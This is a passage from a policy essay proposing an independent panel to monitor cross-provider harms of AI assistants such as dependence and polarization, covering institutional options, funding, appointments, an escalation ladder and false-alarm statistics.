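Stein and colleagues favour government leadership because governments can make reporting compulsory, act as a neutral party and pay for the follow-up. Under a voluntary scheme, the companies that supply the most data may differ from the rest. Governments could start cheaply by asking the officials who already catalogue AI risks to also track public reports of harm. Later, they could add an ombudsman to take complaints. For regular usage data, Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives combined figures from payment companies.

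Their evidence from other industries is encouraging but mixed. Accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. They also warn that where governments promised companies full confidentiality, commercial interests sometimes conflicted with public safety.

The most serious objection to this approach is that it could enable state surveillance. A government that could read people's conversations with chatbots might learn who is ill, who is in the country illegally and who is planning a protest. The monitoring body can reduce this danger by giving the state only totals, keeping conversations in secure research rooms, and working under a law that bars the police and tax authorities from using its records. But a later parliament could repeal that law, so the body should also collect only what it needs.

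### Independent research

Prinstein (2025), a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told the US Senate that research controlled by technology companies has an inherent conflict of interest. Prinstein wants independent researchers to have a legal right of access so that they can check companies' claims and find problems earlier.

Prinstein also helped set up the AI Psychological Research Coalition. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group that supports the coalition, announced its launch in February under the name AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. In October the coalition held its first conference, which its release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (AI Psychological Research Coalition, 2026), describes as a gathering of psychologists and civil society leaders. According to SmarterArticles, participants agreed on seven research priorities,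 including dependency, and planned shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review. None of the seven priorities mentions polarization, though one covers "epistemology and information".

The Center for Humane Technology, another supporter, proposes a system through which researchers could put the same question to every AI company. The system is modeled on Sentinel, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-safety network, in which hospitals and insurers keep their own records, run researchers' queries on them and return only the answers. It would replace one-off partnerships, which require inside contacts and may make researchers hesitate to publish unflattering results. But it would still count people more than once if they use several assistants.

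The coalition is better suited to producing evidence than to delivering verdicts, because several of its backers are campaigners. It describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and the Center for Humane Technology advised the lawyers of a family whose son died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT. These ties do not make the research wrong, but a monitoring body must be able to announce that it found no harm, which would be awkward for organisations that have campaigned against a product.

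### Industry sharing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, under an agreement signed in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) attributes the agreement's success to its narrow scope, which brings together the technical teams that can fix a problem. The arrangement also has rules to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update, reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

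This is the fastest way to get a known fault fixed, but it works best when the companies want the same thing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals use the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, which threaten all of them. The companies may not share an interest in reducing dependence, because a dependent user can be a loyal subscriber. The agreement covers security flaws, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, but it has no category for dependence or polarization.

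The Forum is also not independent of its members. Their fees fund it and their representatives sit on its board, according to *Our mission*. A monitoring body set up this way would be open to industry capture, in which the companies it monitors gain control of its work.

The Forum's advice on reporting is still worth following. It warns that vague definitions produce so many reports that serious ones get lost, and that companies will share less if everything they share can trigger a legal duty to report. Engineers should therefore have a channel outside compulsory reporting for discussing minor faults. The companies benefit from this advice, but the legal protection for pilots who report problems has the same rationale.

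### An international board

*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) proposes a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board. It would look for weaknesses across the world's AI systems and coordinate the response to crises. The main argument for it is that AI companies operate worldwide, but a national regulator has power only in its own country. A single board with government support could stop companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules.

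Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) summarises the plan, which also includes a scientific panel to establish facts and a system similar to arms control. Bremmer and Suleyman want companies to help make the rules because governments neither understand nor control the technology. They warn of regulatory capture and would leave the final veto to states. Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection at the time.

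Their board would deal mainly with threats to international stability, such as AI-designed weapons. It would need the power to remove dangerous models from the internet, and they accept that "some level of online censorship will be necessary". Whatever the merits of that power for weapons, a body that measures polarization should not have it, because officials could use it to remove an assistant whose political answers they disliked. The monitoring body should be able to measure political effects and publish its findings, but not to demand different answers.

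A looser network would be easier to create. National bodies could send standard totals to a shared centre, much as drug regulators send case reports to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. This would help small countries detect rare harms, and it would show whether an effect appears wherever people use assistants or only in one country. Each country would still need its own population survey.

### Are existing agencies enough?

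The best argument against a new institution is that existing bodies can already do most of its work. Health agencies track illness, statistics offices run surveys, consumer regulators can punish deception, and universities can run trials. The effects measured so far are also mostly small. A new agency would cost money, duplicate work and have an interest in finding problems that justify its budget.

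This argument is largely right about collecting data and imposing remedies. It is weaker on judging whether a cross-provider effect is real, because no existing agency is responsible for combining clinic records, surveys and usage data from all providers to make that judgement.

New state laws on AI evaluation do not fill this gap either. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, describes a California law passed in September that lets organisations seek official status as independent evaluators, though no AI company has to use one. An Illinois law requires large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday harms too, but insist that each finding apply only to a particular version in a particular setting.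 That limit is sensible for testing a product, but ten assistants could each pass such a test while people's total use of all ten still reduced their sleep.

A small expert panel with its own analysts could therefore be enough. The statistics office would collect the data, and existing regulators would keep their powers.

### Separating data, judgement and remedies

Under this design, the statistics office gathers usage totals and runs the survey, while clinics and a case-report service supply evidence of harm. The panel judges whether an effect is real, how large it is and what probably caused it. Regulators, courts and parliaments decide on remedies.

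Separating these jobs makes each one easier to do honestly. Providers have less reason to hide figures from an office that cannot fine them, and the panel can change its mind because it has no past penalty to defend. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation, in which evaluators would check products against set requirements but would not decide which risks deserve regulation.

By contrast, the most demanding standard for an oversight body in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) combines guaranteed independence with powers to investigate and to make and enforce rules. This suits a regulator, but a panel that judges uncertain evidence may be more trustworthy without enforcement powers.

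Separating the panel that finds problems from the regulator that can act on them risks leaving known problems unaddressed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is already happening with advanced AI, because the abilities to build, check and stop a system belong to different parties with nothing connecting them. One of the paper's historical examples suggests a remedy. In Sweden, a council of senior judges reviews bills before parliament votes. It cannot block them, but its opinion appears alongside the bill, so a government that ignores it must do so openly. Similarly, a regulator could have 60 days to act on a finding from the panel or publish its reasons for not acting.

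### Funding, appointments and publication

Providers should pay for monitoring but not choose who does it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues, who all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, compare several ways to prevent this.

US law requires listed American companies to pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US government and the motor industry. Separate committees run and review its research. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

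A compulsory fee on providers is the best way to fund a monitoring body, because a provider cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. The fee should be based on revenue, because charging by hours of use would give providers a reason to under-report the exposure figures that the body most needs. A fee alone does not guarantee stable funding. The US Office of Financial Research is funded by a levy, yet its staff was cut. The law should therefore fix the monitoring body's budget for several years at a time.

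The cost need not be high. Suppose a country has 100 million users, and the body surveys 44,000 of them each quarter, enough to detect a rise in dependence from 1.0% to 1.2%. At $25 per interview, the surveys cost $4.4 million a year. If clinic reports, test conversations, staff and audits cost another $10 million, the total is about 14 cents per user per year. Small providers could be exempt from the fee.

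Appointments need as much care as funding, and longer terms would limit how many panel members one government could replace. If nine members serve six-year terms and three leave every two years, a government in office for four years could replace six of them. With nine-year terms and one departure a year, it could replace only four. Universities and professional bodies could nominate some members, and parliament could require cross-party approval. Kalkar and colleagues recommend fixed terms, disclosure of conflicts of interest and recusal for the committee that assigns evaluations in their scheme. The panel could adopt the same rules and bar members from working for a provider for two years after they leave.

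The panel should publish on dates it announces in advance, so that neither ministers nor companies can delay bad news until after an election or a product launch. Each report should include dissenting views and the smallest effect the data could have detected. Without that figure, readers cannot tell evidence of no harm from a study too small to detect harm. If the panel withholds something, it should state why and for how long, as Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest for companies' safety decisions.

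### A response ladder

Changing a product requires much stronger evidence than asking its provider a question. The ladder below is a proposal, and its time limits are only examples.

| Step | Evidence needed | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for more data | One indicator passes its threshold, or someone documents one severe case | Providers answer set questions within 30 days | Panel staff |
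| 2. Investigation | The change lasts two quarters, or a second source shows it | Extra survey questions, review of cases, plans for a trial | Panel |
| 3. Public notice | Two independent sources agree, and changes in counting, publicity or the mix of users do not explain the result | A report on who is affected, by how much, and what remains uncertain | Panel, by recorded vote |
| 4. Product change | A trial or staggered launch links the harm to a feature, or the harm is severe and the change is easy to reverse | The same request to every provider with that feature, and public replies | Panel recommends, providers decide |
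| 5. Regulatory referral | A provider refuses without good reason, or may have broken the law | The regulator acts or explains within 60 days | Regulator, with appeal to a court |

Suppose the share of users aged 18 to 25 who report both harm and a failed attempt to cut down rises from 3.0% to 3.6%. A survey of about 14,000 young users each quarter would have an 80% chance of detecting this rise. Panel staff ask providers what changed and learn that three of the five largest have started sending users unprompted messages late at night. The rise persists for another quarter, and student clinics report more patients who lose sleep because of assistants. The panel issues a notice in which it describes the pattern and states that the cause is unproven.

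To test whether the messages are the cause, the three providers switch them off for three months in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions. All three use the same regions so that people there cannot get the messages from a rival. If failed attempts become less common in those regions, the panel asks all three providers to send such messages only to users who request them. If a provider refuses, the panel refers the matter to the consumer regulator.

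Some cases should move faster. Williams and Scurrell recommend escalating findings by severity rather than by number of incidents, so that one grave case can trigger action when many mild ones do not. This works for an assistant that encourages a teenager's self-harm. But judging by severity alone would miss the effects that most need a cross-provider monitor, which may be mild for each person and affect millions. Williams and Scurrell also want regulators to add up minor signals, and the first step of the ladder allows for both approaches.

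The response to political effects should stop at the third step. The panel could report that voters' opinions have moved towards the assistants' default position, and providers could respond as they wish. A regulator could still act against fraud or illegal campaigning, because those offences do not depend on which opinion is correct.

### The cost of false alarms

A false warning could frighten people away from assistants that help them, including some who have few people to talk to. It would also prompt many new case reports that might seem to confirm it.

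Suppose the panel tracks 20 indicators in six groups of users, or 120 series, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per quarter. With no real changes, the panel would see about six alarms every quarter. If an alarm must recur in the next quarter, the number falls to 0.3. If a second source with the same error rate must also agree, it falls to 0.015, or about one false notice in 17 years.

These safeguards also delay the detection of some real effects and cause others to be missed. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a true change, that change has only a 51% chance of passing all three at the first attempt (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so a news story that affects both the survey and the clinics would cause more false notices than calculated. The panel should therefore ask questions when evidence is weak but issue public notices only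 when it is stronger.

### Testing the monitoring body

The most basic measure of the body's performance is detection time, meaning how long after an effect starts the body first requests data and then issues a public notice. Reviewers can estimate the starting date afterwards, much as researchers worked out when the risk from Vioxx had become detectable. A body could shorten its detection time by issuing warnings about everything, so reviewers should publish its false alarms as well.

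Real effects may be too rare to test the analysts fairly, so an outside auditor should also plant artificial ones. The auditor could add an invented rise in dependence to a copy of the quarterly data and see whether analysts find it. The auditor should leave other copies unchanged to measure how often analysts raise false alarms. The auditor must keep a sealed record of each planted effect and reveal it before anyone contacts a provider or the press. If analysts find 16 of 20, the detection rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. Several years of tests would give a more precise estimate.

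The later steps of the ladder need testing too. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. A yearly exercise could show whether providers can switch off a feature in chosen regions and whether the regulator replies on time. They also caution against treating the number of stops as a score, and consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more revealing. For the panel, this would mean counting the product or policy decisions that its questions and findings changed.

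Outsiders could see some signs of failure, such as providers missing deadlines without consequences or the panel's budget falling after it criticised a large company. It would also be suspicious if the panel never reported an absence of harm, or found nothing beyond what the companies had already announced. Williams and Scurrell warn that audits can become rituals that produce documents without real assurance. They recommend rotating evaluators and protecting whistleblowers.

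The law creating the panel could close it after six years unless parliament votes to renew it. Before that vote, reviewers should compare each of the panel's warnings with what the health agency, the statistics office and the regulators had published by the same date. If those agencies had usually found the problems just as early, parliament should let the panel close and give its budget to them.
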